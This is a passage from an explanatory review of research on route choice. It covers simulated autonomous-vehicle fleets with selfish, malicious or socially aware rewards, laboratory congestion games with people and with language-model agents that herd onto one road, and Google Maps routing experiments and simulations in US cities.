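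Malicious AVs often took the longest route between one pair of places. That route had priority where it met the others, so AVs on it could hold up drivers on the other routes, but their own trips were much longer as a result. In a RouteRL experiment on a small part of Cologne, by contrast, 40 malicious AVs among 100 vehicles slowed the human drivers down and arrived faster themselves.

### A fleet with a central operator

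Jamróz, Akman and colleagues (2025), in *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers*, removed the learning problem by giving the fleet a central operator. Each day, the operator predicts exactly how many human drivers will take each of two routes, then divides its own vehicles between the routes to best meet its goal. The human drivers still learn from their own trips.

There are 1,000 vehicles. Route A takes 5 minutes when empty but fills up quickly, while route B takes 15 minutes when empty and has more capacity. With q vehicles on a route, the travel times in minutes are

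A: 5 · [1 + (q/500)²]

B: 15 · [1 + (q/800)²]

The simulated people also have personal preferences, so some take B even though it is slower. If their estimates are accurate, about 665 of them take A and need 13.8 minutes, and the others take B and need 17.6 minutes. The average trip is 15.1 minutes.

Suppose 100 of these drivers join a selfish fleet. The operator has no preference for B, so it sends all 100 vehicles down A. By the model's formulas, the fleet's average trip falls by nearly a minute, to about 14.2 minutes. A becomes slower, so some human drivers switch to B, and the human drivers' average trip rises by about 15 seconds. The fleet's gain comes partly from making their trips longer.

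Once a selfish fleet's share passed about 25%, everyone benefited. So many of the vehicles on A then belonged to the fleet that the operator gained by moving some to B, as in the earlier example of a fleet on Pigou's two roads. Human drivers gained even more than the fleet did. On nearly empty roads, however, the harm to human drivers grew with the size of the fleet, and in very heavy traffic it made little difference whether a vehicle belonged to the fleet.

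In another experiment, drivers could join or leave the fleet each day. If membership had no benefit other than travel time, a selfish fleet typically ended up with about 20% of vehicles, a share just below the tipping point, at which human drivers still lose. Fleets that deliberately slowed human drivers ended up with a larger share than selfish ones, so a company could have a commercial reason to be malicious. When their share was large, these malicious fleets also made traffic swing back and forth, because the operator could react to each day's traffic faster than people.

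The fleet carries out its plan without error, so these results come from conflict. The operator also forecasts perfectly, which makes it stronger than any real company. A self-organising fleet has no operator, so the plan that helps everyone would again depend on owners accepting the slower route.

### Marginal cost as a reward

The delay that each social AV in Csömör caused barely changed its reward, because the reward was based on average travel time. A better reward would isolate the delay each AV adds for others (its marginal cost), which is also the basis of the optimal toll. In a simulation, researchers can measure this delay directly by rerunning the same day without that AV and comparing everyone else's travel times.

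In *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Psarou, Gorczyca and colleagues (2025) first tried this on the network with the yield sign, again with 10 AVs and 12 human drivers. In one sampled case, an AV on the long route added 21 seconds to the trip of an AV waiting at the yield sign. A selfish AV never receives information about such a delay, because the delay affects another vehicle.

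AVs trained with a selfish reward averaged 62 to 66 seconds per trip across three algorithms. Adding marginal cost to the reward cut this to 57 to 59 seconds, and cut the human drivers' average from 64–70 seconds to 51–52. Two of the algorithms came close to the best solution after about 100 days of training. Both groups gained because the selfish AVs' problem in this case was poor coordination, and the new reward gave each AV immediate feedback when it was delaying others.

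The reward also gave extreme weight to delaying other vehicles. A function converted every delay of more than about 2 seconds to a value close to 1, and the researchers added up these values and multiplied their sum by 200. Delaying one more vehicle therefore counted as much as adding 200 seconds to the AV's own trip. In effect, the AVs learned to delay as few vehicles as possible. This happened to be best for them too, because the user equilibrium on this network is also the system optimum.

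On most road networks the two differ. The researchers therefore ran a small test with 111 vehicles in Saint-Arnoult, where 10 AVs trained for 300 days with a much lower weight. The AVs' combined travel time fell by 7.2 seconds, with a single AV accounting for 7.1 of them. Total travel time for all vehicles fell by 5 seconds out of about 27,500, less than the variation between runs. The test provides almost no evidence either way.

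### The Ingolstadt experiment

Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, ran a much larger test. Each AV i receives the reward

rᵢ = −eᵢ − β · mᵢ

where eᵢ is its own travel time and mᵢ is its marginal cost, the total time it adds to all other vehicles' trips. The weight β determines how much this matters, and at β = 0 the AV is selfish.

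Suppose one route takes an AV 240 seconds and delays other vehicles by a total of 90 seconds, while another takes 246 seconds and delays them by 10. A selfish AV takes the first route. If the AV instead weights the delay to others by β = 0.1, the first route scores −(240 + 9) = −249 and the second −(246 + 1) = −247, so it takes the second. Its own trip is then 6 seconds longer, and the total delay to other vehicles falls by 80 seconds.

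The researchers simulated 1,035 vehicles, each with four possible routes, on the street network of Ingolstadt. People commuted for 300 days. AVs then replaced 40% of them and trained for 10,000 days, followed by a 100-day test. The table shows how much travel time each group saved compared with before the AVs were introduced, and negative numbers mean longer trips. The figures after ± show the spread between three repeated runs.

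| AVs with marginal cost in their reward | Human drivers | AVs | All vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all selfish) | −1.66% ± 0.19 | +3.74% ± 0.75 | +0.50% ± 0.41 |
| All | −1.06% ± 0.17 | +3.79% ± 0.71 | +0.88% ± 0.39 |
| The most influential 50% | −1.17% ± 0.18 | +3.78% ± 0.72 | +0.81% ± 0.39 |
| The most influential 40% | −1.25% ± 0.17 | +3.78% ± 0.73 | +0.76% ± 0.38 |
| The most influential 10% | −1.50% ± 0.19 | +3.78% ± 0.74 | +0.61% ± 0.40 |
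| A random 10% | −1.60% ± 0.18 | +3.75% ± 0.72 | +0.54% ± 0.39 |

Selfish AVs shortened their own trips by 3.74% and lengthened human drivers' trips by 1.66%. This is conflict, as in Csömör, because the AVs achieve their own goal and leave other people worse off. When all AVs had a marginal-cost weight of 0.1, the increase for human drivers fell to 1.06%. That improvement of 0.60 percentage points is about three times the spread between runs, so it is probably real, although there were only three runs.

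Psarou and colleagues also conclude that the AVs themselves are better off when they act socially. The evidence for this is very weak, because the AVs' extra gain is 0.05 points and the spread between runs is about 0.7. A safer reading is that a small social weight did not measurably harm the AVs. The improvement for all vehicles together, 0.38 points, is also no larger than the spread.

All these effects are small in absolute terms. If trips average about 4.2 minutes, as in the URB test on the same network, selfish AVs save about 9 seconds each and human drivers lose about 4 seconds. The marginal-cost reward reduces the human drivers' loss by about 1.5 seconds.

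### Why a higher weight made traffic worse

A higher weight should bring traffic closer to the system optimum. At β = 1, the reward has the same effect as the optimal toll, so any choice that raises an AV's reward lowers total travel time by the same amount.

The experiments showed the opposite. In Ingolstadt, raising the weight from 0.1 to 0.2 improved human drivers' result by only 0.1 points, while the AVs' result fell by 1.3 points and the overall result by 0.5, leaving the total gain slightly smaller than with selfish AVs. In Provins, the second town in the study, overall travel times got worse at a weight of 1, even though every AV's goal then matches the system optimum.

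The likely cause is that the AVs fail to learn which routes maximise their reward. At a high weight, the reward depends mostly on small changes in the trips of hundreds of other vehicles, and these changes also depend on what all the other AVs do that day. If this is right, a higher weight reduces the conflict with human drivers but brings back miscoordination among the AVs. Çolak and colleagues' calculations for five cities also found the largest gains at low weights, but a higher weight never did harm in their model because it involved no learning.

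### Which AVs bear the cost

With about 414 AVs and 10,000 days of training, measuring every AV's marginal cost takes more than 4 million extra simulations. To reduce this number, the researchers sampled 800,000 combinations of route choices and ranked vehicles by how much the average total travel time differed between their routes. Only the highest-ranked AVs had marginal cost included in their reward, and the others kept a selfish reward.

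Applying it to the top 40% kept about two-thirds of the benefit for human drivers and needed about 40% fewer simulations, counting those for the ranking. When only the top 10% had it, their trips were 0.18% longer than before AVs arrived, while the selfish AVs' trips were 4.21% shorter. On a 4.2-minute trip, the difference is about 11 seconds.

Influential AVs may differ from the rest in other ways, such as starting from busier streets and having less to gain. When a random 10% had marginal cost in their reward, they gained 3.45%, compared with 3.78% for the selfish AVs, so the social reward may explain only part of the larger gap. Still, the benefit to human drivers depends most on the cars whose owners would have the most reason to switch the reward off.

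Calculating a car's marginal cost means rerunning the day without that car, which can't be done on a real road, but the calculation is necessary only during training. A trained AV chooses its route from its destination, its departure time and the recent travel times of vehicles on the same trip. V2V messages could supply those travel times if enough such vehicles were in range, so a self-organising fleet could use this method on the road once trained.

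### Why these AVs succeeded where others failed

The 2026 study found gains in Ingolstadt, whereas URB's best learning algorithm there made the AVs' trips 8% longer than the average before AVs were introduced. Both used the same network, number of vehicles and share of AVs. Differences in method may explain the conflicting results, as the 2026 study used a different algorithm, REINFORCE, trained it for longer and gave its AVs estimates of the travel time on each route.

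The simulated people also differ: in URB they always take the route they expect to be fastest, while in the 2026 study they choose partly at random and sometimes take a slower one. An AV that replaces a person in the 2026 study can gain just by choosing more consistently, without any skill at predicting other vehicles. Jamróz and colleagues found that small selfish fleets gained more when human choices were further from the fastest route. Some of the 3.74% may therefore come from the simulated drivers' imperfect choices, and AVs might gain less among real drivers who use a navigation app.

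### Simulated people who stop adapting

In most of these experiments, the simulated human drivers stop learning when the AVs arrive. This makes training easier, but real drivers would look for another route if theirs became slower.

The assumption made a large difference on the network with the yield sign. In one version of that experiment, each human driver had a 10% chance of switching to the other route, and traffic drifted from the good equilibrium towards the bad one. With MAPPO, human drivers' trips averaged 78 seconds, compared with 51 when they couldn't switch. But a fixed chance of switching is a crude model of people, who normally switch because they expect to save time.

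The Csömör result is more reassuring because people there resumed learning for the last 2,000 days and selfish AVs still kept their advantage. The figures in the table come from the end of that period. Human drivers also adapt in Jamróz and colleagues' model, and small selfish fleets still gain at their expense. The conflict between selfish AVs and human drivers therefore doesn't depend on people failing to adapt, but its size might. If people in the Ingolstadt experiment could adapt, they might avoid part of the 1.66% loss.

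### Fixed trips and few routes

Every simulated vehicle makes the same trip at the same time each day. In Csömör, for instance, each AV learns from its own experience of a single commute. Robotaxis make different trips all day and would need a rule that works for any trip, which is harder to learn. Real traffic also varies because people work from home, leave late or go somewhere else, which would add more noise to the rewards the AVs learn from.

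The vehicles also had only two to four routes to choose from, whereas the number of possible routes across a real city is astronomically large. Jamróz and colleagues argue that more routes would give a fleet more chances to outdo human drivers. More routes would also make learning harder, and the algorithms in URB already struggled with four. URB left out trips for which its software couldn't generate enough different routes, so its results describe drivers who have several options. A citywide fleet would include many vehicles that don't.

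Each experiment also has only one group of AVs. In a real city, several companies might train fleets at the same time, each with its own reward. Each fleet would then have to learn in traffic that its competitors were changing, so the fleets could both miscoordinate and conflict with one another.

### Where a fleet could train

In their study of the network with the yield sign, Psarou and colleagues argue that no current simulator is accurate enough to train AVs for real cities, mainly because researchers can't yet predict how people choose routes and respond to change. Training on public roads would avoid this problem but expose other drivers to years of experiments by the AVs. A company could train its vehicles in a simulator first, but they would still have to adjust in real traffic, and the less accurately the simulator had modelled the city's drivers, the longer that would take.

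## Laboratory experiments with people and AI agents

In laboratory experiments, real people choose routes, usually over many rounds, whereas the commuters in the learning simulations follow rules that researchers wrote. All players choose at the same time, the travel time on each road depends on how many players took it, and shorter trips earn more money. More recently, researchers have run the same kind of game with AI agents that use large language models, the text-generating programs behind chatbots.

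### People on two roads

In *Commuters route choice behaviour* (2007), Selten, Chmura and colleagues had groups of 18 people, mostly students, choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. A trip took 6 + 2n units of time on the main road and 12 + 3n on the side road, where n is the number of people on that road. At the user equilibrium, 12 people take the main road and 6 take the side road, and every trip takes 30 units.

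In six of the groups, people learned only their own travel time after each round. In the other six, they also learned the time on the road they hadn't taken. On average, both versions came very close to equilibrium, with 5.98 and 6.06 people on the side road.

But the number of people on the side road kept varying through the last rounds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 to 1.9, and about a quarter of the players changed roads each round. By the experiment's formulas, this variation adds less than 1 unit to a 30-unit trip.

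People who knew the travel times on both roads switched slightly less than those who didn't, 4.3 people per round compared with 4.8, probably because they no longer had to try the other road to find out how busy it was. Herding theory might suggest the opposite. People who changed roads often tended to earn less than those who stayed put.

Selten and colleagues classified 44% of the players as direct responders, who tend to leave a road after a slow trip. Another 14% were contrary responders, who tend to leave after a fast trip because they expect the road to attract others. The rest fitted neither type. When some people leave a crowded road and others stay because they expect it to empty, their reactions partly cancel out.

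### People on Braess networks

*Choice of routes in congested traffic networks* (Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues, 2009) tested whether Braess's paradox occurs with real players. In the simpler experiment, groups of 18 people chose between two routes for 40 rounds. Each route had a narrow road, where each player lost 10 points for every player using it, and a wide road, where each player always lost 210. For another 40 rounds, a free link let players use both narrow roads and avoid the wide ones. After every round, players learned which routes the others had taken.

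Without the link, players should split evenly between the two routes and lose 300 points each. With it, the only equilibrium has all 18 players taking the link and losing 360. *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior* (Goodyear, Guo and Johari, 2025), which later repeated the experiment with AI agents, lists the averages for human players. Without the link, 9.02 people took one route and 8.98 took the other. With it, 14.8 of the 18 took the link. At those averages, each player loses about 336 points, roughly 12% more than without the link.

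Gisches and Rapoport (2012), in *Degrading network capacity may improve performance*, report that players' choices slowly approached the equilibrium as they gained experience. The average over all rounds therefore understates how close the players eventually came to it. Traffic varied from round to round, and this variation shrank very slowly.

Gisches and Rapoport then ran a larger version, with four routes before the new links opened and six afterwards. Ten groups of 18 people played each network for 60 rounds. People in five groups saw the traffic on every road, while those in the other five saw only the traffic on the roads they had used, like a car that relies on its own measurements. Average choices approached the equilibrium in both conditions, so the paradox appeared even when people had limited information. At equilibrium, the new links raise the cost of a trip from 190 to 240.

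### Informing some people or everyone

*Congestion Information and Efficiency* (Noussair and Qiao, 2026) examines how many drivers should have information about past congestion. Players were in groups of six in which nobody, half the group or everyone had this information. Each player who took one route added 1 point to its cost, and each player who took the other added 2 points, so the best split was four players on the first route and two on the second, with everyone paying 4 points.

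Informing everyone made the groups less efficient in the early rounds. Later, as people adjusted, groups with some or all players informed did better than groups with none informed. An app or a fleet that looks harmful in its first weeks might therefore become useful, and a short trial might not show this.

Simulations in Noussair and Qiao's *Online Appendices to Congestion Information and Efficiency* (2025) suggest a reason for the early losses. Informed players move towards the route that would have been better in the last round, which helps if only a few do. Simulated players could respond more or less sharply to past payoffs. With the best level of response for each condition, the average cost over 40 rounds was 4.59 points with nobody informed, 4.09 with half the group informed and 4.12 with everyone informed. Once three of the other five players had information, a simulated player gained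 nothing by getting it too.

### Fifty AI agents and four traffic reports

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had groups of 50 AI agents play a two-road game. Every agent used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini language model with step-by-step reasoning switched off, and the agents couldn't communicate with one another.

Each agent received the rules, a sentence describing its tolerance for delays, the roads it had taken and its travel times over the last five days, and that day's traffic report. The instructions asked it to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. It then chose a road and gave a one-sentence reason. Each run lasted 60 days, with random choices on the first day.

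With n of the N drivers on it, a road takes 20 + 80n/N minutes. An even split gives everyone a 60-minute trip, while a road that carries everyone takes 100 minutes. If a share p of the drivers takes one of the roads, the average trip in minutes is

T = 60 + 160 · (p − ½)²

The researchers compared four kinds of report, with ten runs for each:

| Daily report | Median trip (minutes) | Agents changing roads each day | Agents choosing the road that was quieter the day before |
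|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 99% | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel times | 71 | 66% | 69% |
| Tip naming the less crowded road | 64 | 71% | 54% |
| Tip, with a warning that many others may follow it | 95 | 7% | 4% |

If every agent had tossed a coin, the average would have been 60.8 minutes.

Without a report, the agents herded from one road to the other. In one run, all 29 agents on the slower road switched on the same day, while 19 of the other 21 stayed. That put 48 of the 50 agents on the same road, and the crowd then moved back and forth. The agents had no shared information, only their own recent trips, but they reacted to those trips in the same way.

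The tip worked best because about half the agents followed it. That was how this model happened to respond to the tip, and nothing in the game's design ensured it.

### How the warning kept a road empty

When the tip came with the warning, about 96% of the agents used the same road, and almost none of them switched. With a split of 47 to 3, the crowded road takes 20 + 80 · 47/50 = 95.2 minutes. An agent who switched would be the fourth on the other road and would take 20 + 80 · 4/50 = 26.4 minutes. Any one of the 47 could have saved 69 minutes by switching, so this isn't a user equilibrium.

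Each agent probably predicted that the others would rush to the empty road, so it stayed on the crowded one. Because they all did this, the empty road stayed empty, and the next day's report contained the same tip and the same warning. In one analysed run, 89% of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. A model's stated reason doesn't necessarily reflect how it reached its choice, but the behaviour fits this explanation.

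The agents didn't correct this mistake with experience. An agent whose trip took 95 minutes could have worked out from the rules that almost everyone was on its road. In separate runs with 20 agents, the few that tried the empty road had a very fast trip but almost always went back the next day. Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten original runs to day 100, and the congestion persisted in all ten.

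Adding yesterday's travel times to the warning showed agents how fast the other road had been, but reduced the average trip only from 95 to 86 minutes. Adding the same times to the plain tip increased the average trip from 64 to 80 minutes, because too many agents followed the tip and traffic swung between the roads.

The exact wording of the warning also mattered. A more forceful version put almost every agent on the same road. One paraphrase of the original warning had the same effect, but another led to 83-minute trips and more switching. All the versions mean much the same, so a developer would have had trouble predicting these differences from the text.

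### Warning only some of the agents

Ezaki and colleagues also gave the warning to part of a group, while the other agents received yesterday's travel times. In groups of 20, the median trips were:

| Agents with the warning | Median trip (minutes) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 71 |
| 5 | 65 |
| 10 | 69 |
| 15 | 80 |
| 20 | 95 |

A few warned agents helped because the two reports caused opposite errors. When agents saw yesterday's times, about 69.5% of them chose the road that had been quieter, which was too many. Of those who received the warning, only 3.8% did. If a share x of the group has the warning and each agent keeps responding as before, the share choosing the quieter road is

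0.695 · (1 − x) + 0.038 · x

This equals one half at x ≈ 0.30, or 15 warned agents in a group of 50. About 24 of the other 35 agents and at most one warned agent would choose the quieter road, for a total of about 25.

The best results came near this point, with 5 of 20 agents warned and 12 of 50. But traffic was less even than the formula predicts, partly because the formula ignores day-to-day variation. With 12 of 50 agents warned, trips took 63.5 minutes instead of the predicted 60.2. The best share also depends on how this model responds to these two reports, so 30% isn't a general target.

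### People with the same reports

Ezaki and colleagues then recruited 480 people online, who played in 36 groups. Half of the people played in 12 groups without any agents. Each group had 20 players and played 40 rounds. Six of the groups without agents saw yesterday's travel times, and the other six saw the tip with the warning.

People split almost evenly between the roads with either report, though about 44% of them changed roads each round. Their trips averaged 62.0 minutes with the travel times and 61.8 with the warning, about what a group of 20 would average if each person chose by coin toss. Groups of 20 GPT agents averaged 73 minutes with the travel times and 96 with the warning.

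Some people mostly took the road named in the tip, others mostly avoided it, and these habits were fairly stable between the first and second halves of a session. The agents hardly differed from one another. In the groups with the warning, 98 of 100 agents took the quieter road in fewer than 10% of rounds, compared with 11 of 120 people.

As with Selten and colleagues' direct and contrary responders, this variety could explain why people stayed near balance, but the experiment doesn't prove it. The comparison also isn't entirely fair to the agents, because only they were instructed to think about how others would react. That instruction may have encouraged the anticipation that kept them off the empty road.

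### People who share the road with agents

The other 240 people played in 24 mixed groups of 20 players. All players received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many, and the agents weren't told that any people were playing.

| Agents in the group | People's average trip (minutes) | Agents' average trip (minutes) | Whole group (minutes) | People choosing the quieter road |
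|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 | 65% |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 | 83% |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 | 91% |

With 5 or 10 agents, people could balance the traffic by taking the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents on one road, the five people were too few to do this, because even if they all took the other road, it would carry only a quarter of the traffic. Trips would then take 40 minutes for the people and 80 for the agents, and the results were close to this.

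People in these groups learned to use the empty road. With 15 agents, 62% of people chose it in rounds 2 to 5 and 95% in the last ten rounds. They didn't need to know much about the other players to learn this. People in groups with 5 agents guessed on average that 63% of the players were AI, when the true share was 25%.

In this experiment the people benefited and the agents lost out, the reverse of what happened with selfish AVs in the simulations of Csömör and Ingolstadt. This is easy to miss in the average for the whole group, because 71 minutes looks much better than the 96 minutes in groups made up only of agents. If each agent had been choosing a route for an owner, that owner could have cut an 80-minute trip to 44 minutes by ignoring the agent's choice.

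The evidence that traffic split less evenly as the number of agents grew is fairly strong, though the formal test is weaker than its p-value suggests. The 24 groups formed eight sets, and in every set traffic was less even with 15 agents than with 5. That gives a p-value of 0.004 if the sets are independent, but some of them shared recruitment sessions. When the researchers treated linked sets as one unit, too few units remained for a statistically significant result. They also completed the last six groups after seeing earlier results. In groups of 15, however, the split is necessarily uneven once all the agents take the same road.

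### Other models and reasoning

The warning didn't affect every model as strongly. Ezaki and colleagues ran groups of 50 agents with models from Anthropic and Google, and with a newer OpenAI model, GPT-6 Luna. They also switched on reasoning, which lets a model work through a problem before it answers. These are average trips over five runs:

| Model | Tip only (minutes) | Tip and warning (minutes) |
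|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini, no reasoning | 65.2 | 94.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low reasoning | 66.9 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, medium reasoning | 62.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 67.8 | 78.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (default) | 92.4 | 89.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.3 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78.1 | 83.3 |

Reasoning helped GPT-5.4 mini a great deal, but the warning still made its trips longer. With the warning, trips were longer at the medium reasoning setting than at the low one.

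The most troubling result came from GPT-6 Luna, whose agents got stuck on one road in all ten runs at the default setting, with or without the warning. Their stated reasons often mentioned other drivers switching even when the report contained only the tip, so they apparently anticipated the switching without being warned. A newer model that reasons more can therefore do worse than an older one that reasons less.

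The Claude and Gemini agents never got fully stuck by the researchers' definition, which requires that at most 20% of agents change roads each day. But in three of the five Claude runs with the warning, the share was less than one percentage point above that limit. Both models' agents also had long trips with the tip alone, so the small effect of the warning doesn't mean that they played well.

### How agents see their past trips

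A language model keeps no memory between calls, so the developer has to include past rounds in the model's prompt. Goodyear and colleagues tested how much the form of this history matters, using 18 agents that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents played 40 rounds on each of the two networks from Rapoport and colleagues' simpler experiment.

The researchers varied the history they gave each agent in three ways. The agent saw either the full transcript of earlier rounds, including its own answers, or a short summary. It saw either everyone's routes or only its own, and either its payoff or its regret, which is how much more it would have earned on the best route.

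The table shows how many of the 18 agents took the new link on average. At equilibrium all 18 would take it, and in the human experiment 14.8 did.

| History | Full transcript | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's routes, payoff | 4.7 | 10.9 |
| Own route, payoff | 8.3 | 15.9 |
| Everyone's routes, regret | 9.9 | 17.4 |
| Own route, regret | 17.5 | 17.7 |

The same model with the same rules could therefore seem either much less inclined than people to take the link or slightly more inclined. Regret had a large effect in this network because the link is never worse than the other routes, so agents could almost read the best route from the regret figures. Regret had less effect in the network without the link, where neither route is inherently better.

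Summaries helped in both networks. In the two-route network, the quieter route carried only about 15% of the agents when they had full transcripts and about 40% when they had summaries, which is roughly what would happen if each agent tossed a coin. The researchers read the answers informally and suggest that agents with full transcripts often considered only the last round. Agents who saw everyone's routes tried to predict what others would do and sometimes drew the wrong conclusion, which also happened in the warning experiment.

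Play closer to equilibrium can be worse for the players. On the network with the link, the equilibrium is the bad outcome of Braess's paradox, and agents with summaries generally earned less there than agents with full transcripts.

It is less clear how much history explains the results with the warning. Ezaki and colleagues found that agents who saw all their past trips got stuck just like those who saw only five, but they didn't test regret. A daily note that the other road would have saved 69 minutes might have changed the agents' choices, although the previous day's travel times contained almost the same information and had only a limited effect.

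### The same model in every vehicle

The agents in a group had different travel histories and slightly different attitudes to delay, but not different enough to make them choose differently. A fleet whose vehicles all ran one model could have the same weakness even without a central controller, because identical software can coordinate vehicles that never exchange a message. This can help or harm depending on the situation, since the same agents that got stuck when given the warning had nearly the best possible trips when given only the tip.

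A test with one vehicle wouldn't reveal the problem, because avoiding a road that others are about to fill is sensible for a single driver and becomes a mistake only when everyone does it. Developers would need to test many copies of the agent together, with the exact messages that the vehicles will receive.

A change in those messages could also move nearly the whole fleet at once. On day 31 of some runs, Ezaki and colleagues replaced the tip and warning with yesterday's travel times. That day, between 96 and 100% of the agents chose the road that had been nearly empty, so the jam moved there and trips took 94 to 100 minutes. Trip times fell to around 70 minutes within several days. The agents had responded to the new report together but hadn't formed a lasting habit. Introducing a change to a few vehicles at a time might avoid such a jump.

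Each day, all agents given the same kind of report received identical text, as users of an app might. In a self-organising fleet, cars would receive different V2V reports depending on which vehicles were nearby. The experiment with groups in which only some members were warned suggests that such differences could spread traffic more evenly, but none of these studies tested local messages.

Using models from several companies might also help, though perhaps less than hoped, because the warning made GPT, Claude and Gemini agents all more likely to avoid the quieter road. Ezaki and colleagues didn't mix models within a group, so the effect of combining them is unknown.

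### Real networks, routing software and stakes

These games are much simpler than driving. The largest network had six routes, and the experiments with AI agents used only two or three. Players chose once per round and couldn't change route when they saw a queue. Travel times followed a known formula, with no crashes, no traffic lights and no queues left over from the previous round. A real driver who avoided an empty road would also have more chances to notice the mistake, for example by seeing the road from a junction or on a map.

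Vehicles would also normally choose routes with purpose-built software rather than a language model that reads a traffic bulletin. Such software compares numbers, so it can't misread a sentence, but it can still herd. Ezaki and colleagues ran the same game with a simple learning program that estimates each road's travel time and usually takes the faster one. Its trips took 61 minutes without reports and 91 minutes with the previous day's travel times, because all the copies reacted to the same figures and traffic swung between the roads. The same report had shortened the GPT agents' trips. The program's settings were fixed in advance, and a designer could reduce the swings by making it respond less strongly or choose more randomly.

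The stakes were small for people, and the agents had none. Ezaki and colleagues paid each person £4.50 plus a bonus of up to £2 based on their average travel time over 40 rounds. Under their formula, cutting one trip by 69 minutes earned a person about 4 pence more. People driving to work might try harder to find the faster road. That could make them better at using roads that AI agents avoid, or more likely to crowd onto the same one.

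## Field experiments and studies of navigation apps

For six months, Google changed the routes that Google Maps recommended in ten large US cities to test whether spreading drivers out would speed up traffic. *Nature Cities* published the results as "Urban congestion relief experiments through routing-app interventions". Arora and Kreidieh (2026) summarise them in *The power of collaboration* and call the experiment the first large-scale study of its kind on real roads. Google's servers calculated all the routes, so the drivers didn't coordinate with one another.

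### The experiment in ten cities

In each city, the researchers chose about 100 road segments that were often congested. They set the routing software to penalise these segments, so that it would prefer other roads of a similar type if the trip took about as long.

Suppose a trip takes 20 minutes on a targeted highway and 20.5 minutes on another highway. If the software adds a minute to the targeted highway's score, it recommends the other one. It still recommends the targeted highway to a driver whose only alternative takes 25 minutes. The recommendation changed for fewer than 2% of the trips that Google observed, probably because few of them had an alternative so close in travel time.

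| Roads | Median change in speed |
|---|---|
| Targeted segments | about +2% |
| All affected segments | about +0.35% |
| All affected segments, morning and afternoon peaks | about +0.5% |

The affected segments include the roads that gained traffic and those that lost it. Vehicles on the targeted segments also used 0.5 to 1% less fuel.

A driver who spends ten minutes on targeted segments would save about 12 seconds, and one who spends ten minutes on affected roads in general would save about two. Nobody would notice savings this small, but if people in a city spend a total of a million hours a day on the affected roads, they would save about 3,500 of those hours.

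The Bureau of Public Roads formula may explain why so few trips can matter. If congestion doubles the travel time on a segment, and delay rises with the fourth power of traffic, removing 1% of the cars cuts the delay by about 4% and the travel time by about 2%, which matches the gain on the targeted segments.

### Why whole cities switched together

App companies normally test a new feature by giving it to randomly chosen users and comparing them with everyone else, but this can give the wrong answer when the feature affects which routes drivers take.

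Comparing the drivers an app diverts with those it doesn't can make a helpful diversion look harmful. Suppose a highway takes 10 + n/100 minutes with n cars on it, and a longer road always takes 21 minutes. If 1,000 cars all use the highway, every trip takes 20 minutes. If the app then diverts 100 of these cars, chosen at random, to the longer road, they take 21 minutes and the 900 still on the highway take 19. The diverted drivers are two minutes slower than the others, yet the average trip has fallen from 20 minutes to 19.2. The comparison is misleading because the diversion also shortened the other 900 trips, so they no longer show how long a trip would have taken without it.

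The error can also go the other way. If an app sends its users down a shortcut and they slow the people already driving there, the users look even better off by comparison.

Google avoided this problem with a switchback experiment, which alternates a whole city between two settings on different days. On treatment days, the new costs applied to every trip that would have used a targeted segment. On the other days, the software worked as usual. The researchers could then compare all the traffic between the two sets of days. Strict alternation would also balance the days of the week, because a Monday with the new costs would be followed by a Monday without them.

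Crashes, weather and events make some days much slower than others, so a switchback needs many days to detect a small effect. If a city's average speed varies by 3% from day to day, a comparison of 90 treatment days with 90 normal days has a standard error of about 0.45 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.35% effect. With ten such cities, the standard error of the average falls to about 0.14 points, which is small enough to detect the effect.

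The researchers analysed the ten cities together, using a statistical model in which the estimate for each city or hour draws on those for the others. This makes the overall result more precise but pulls each city's estimate towards the average. If the change slowed traffic in one city, the model could understate the slowdown. In their summary, Arora and Kreidieh give only averages across the cities.

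A switchback also can't show how people would respond to a permanent change. Drivers who don't use the app are unlikely to learn that a highway is faster if it is faster only every other day. If it were faster every day, some of them would probably move to it, as the selfish drivers in Pigou's example do, and use up part of the gain. Others might start driving at rush hour because the roads had improved.

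### Who got the extra traffic

Arora and Kreidieh illustrate the diversion with a map of Atlanta. Traffic moved from the central highway to a larger number of roads, mostly around the edge of the region. Each of these roads gained less traffic than the busiest segments lost. Arora and Kreidieh report that the outer roads kept higher average speeds even though they carried more vehicles.

Some streets may still have become slower without this showing in the average speed. Average speed also doesn't measure noise, exhaust fumes or the danger to people crossing the road, which matter to residents even if traffic flows freely. Google's preference for roads of a similar type should have kept most diverted cars off residential streets, but the summary gives no figures for people living along the roads that gained traffic.

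The diverted drivers may also have lost some time, because the software sometimes chose an alternative that was only about as fast. Arora and Kreidieh don't say how much time, or whether Google told drivers or city governments about the experiment. They point out that people who don't use the app shared the benefits. Those people also shared the costs, and someone living beside one of the outer roads couldn't have avoided them by uninstalling the app.

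### Savings for app users in Salt Lake City

The ten-city experiment compared two versions of Google Maps, so it doesn't show whether a city is better off with navigation apps than without them. Researchers can't easily remove the apps from a real city for comparison, so they have fed app routes into traffic simulators.

Arora, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, simulated Salt Lake City in SUMO, with 45,000 road segments and between 82,500 and 137,000 trips an hour. They reproduced the traffic of one day in December 2020, using vehicle counts from the city's sensors and the location histories of people who had agreed to share them. In the first simulation, all vehicles took routes people had driven. In the second, some vehicles, one for each request to Google Maps for directions, took the fastest of several routes the app suggested. The simulator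 updated its travel times every ten minutes, but vehicles couldn't change their route after setting off.

The vehicles that followed the app cut their travel time by an average of 6.5% and their CO₂ emissions by 1.7%. Roughly half of them got a new route, and those cut their travel time by 12.5%.

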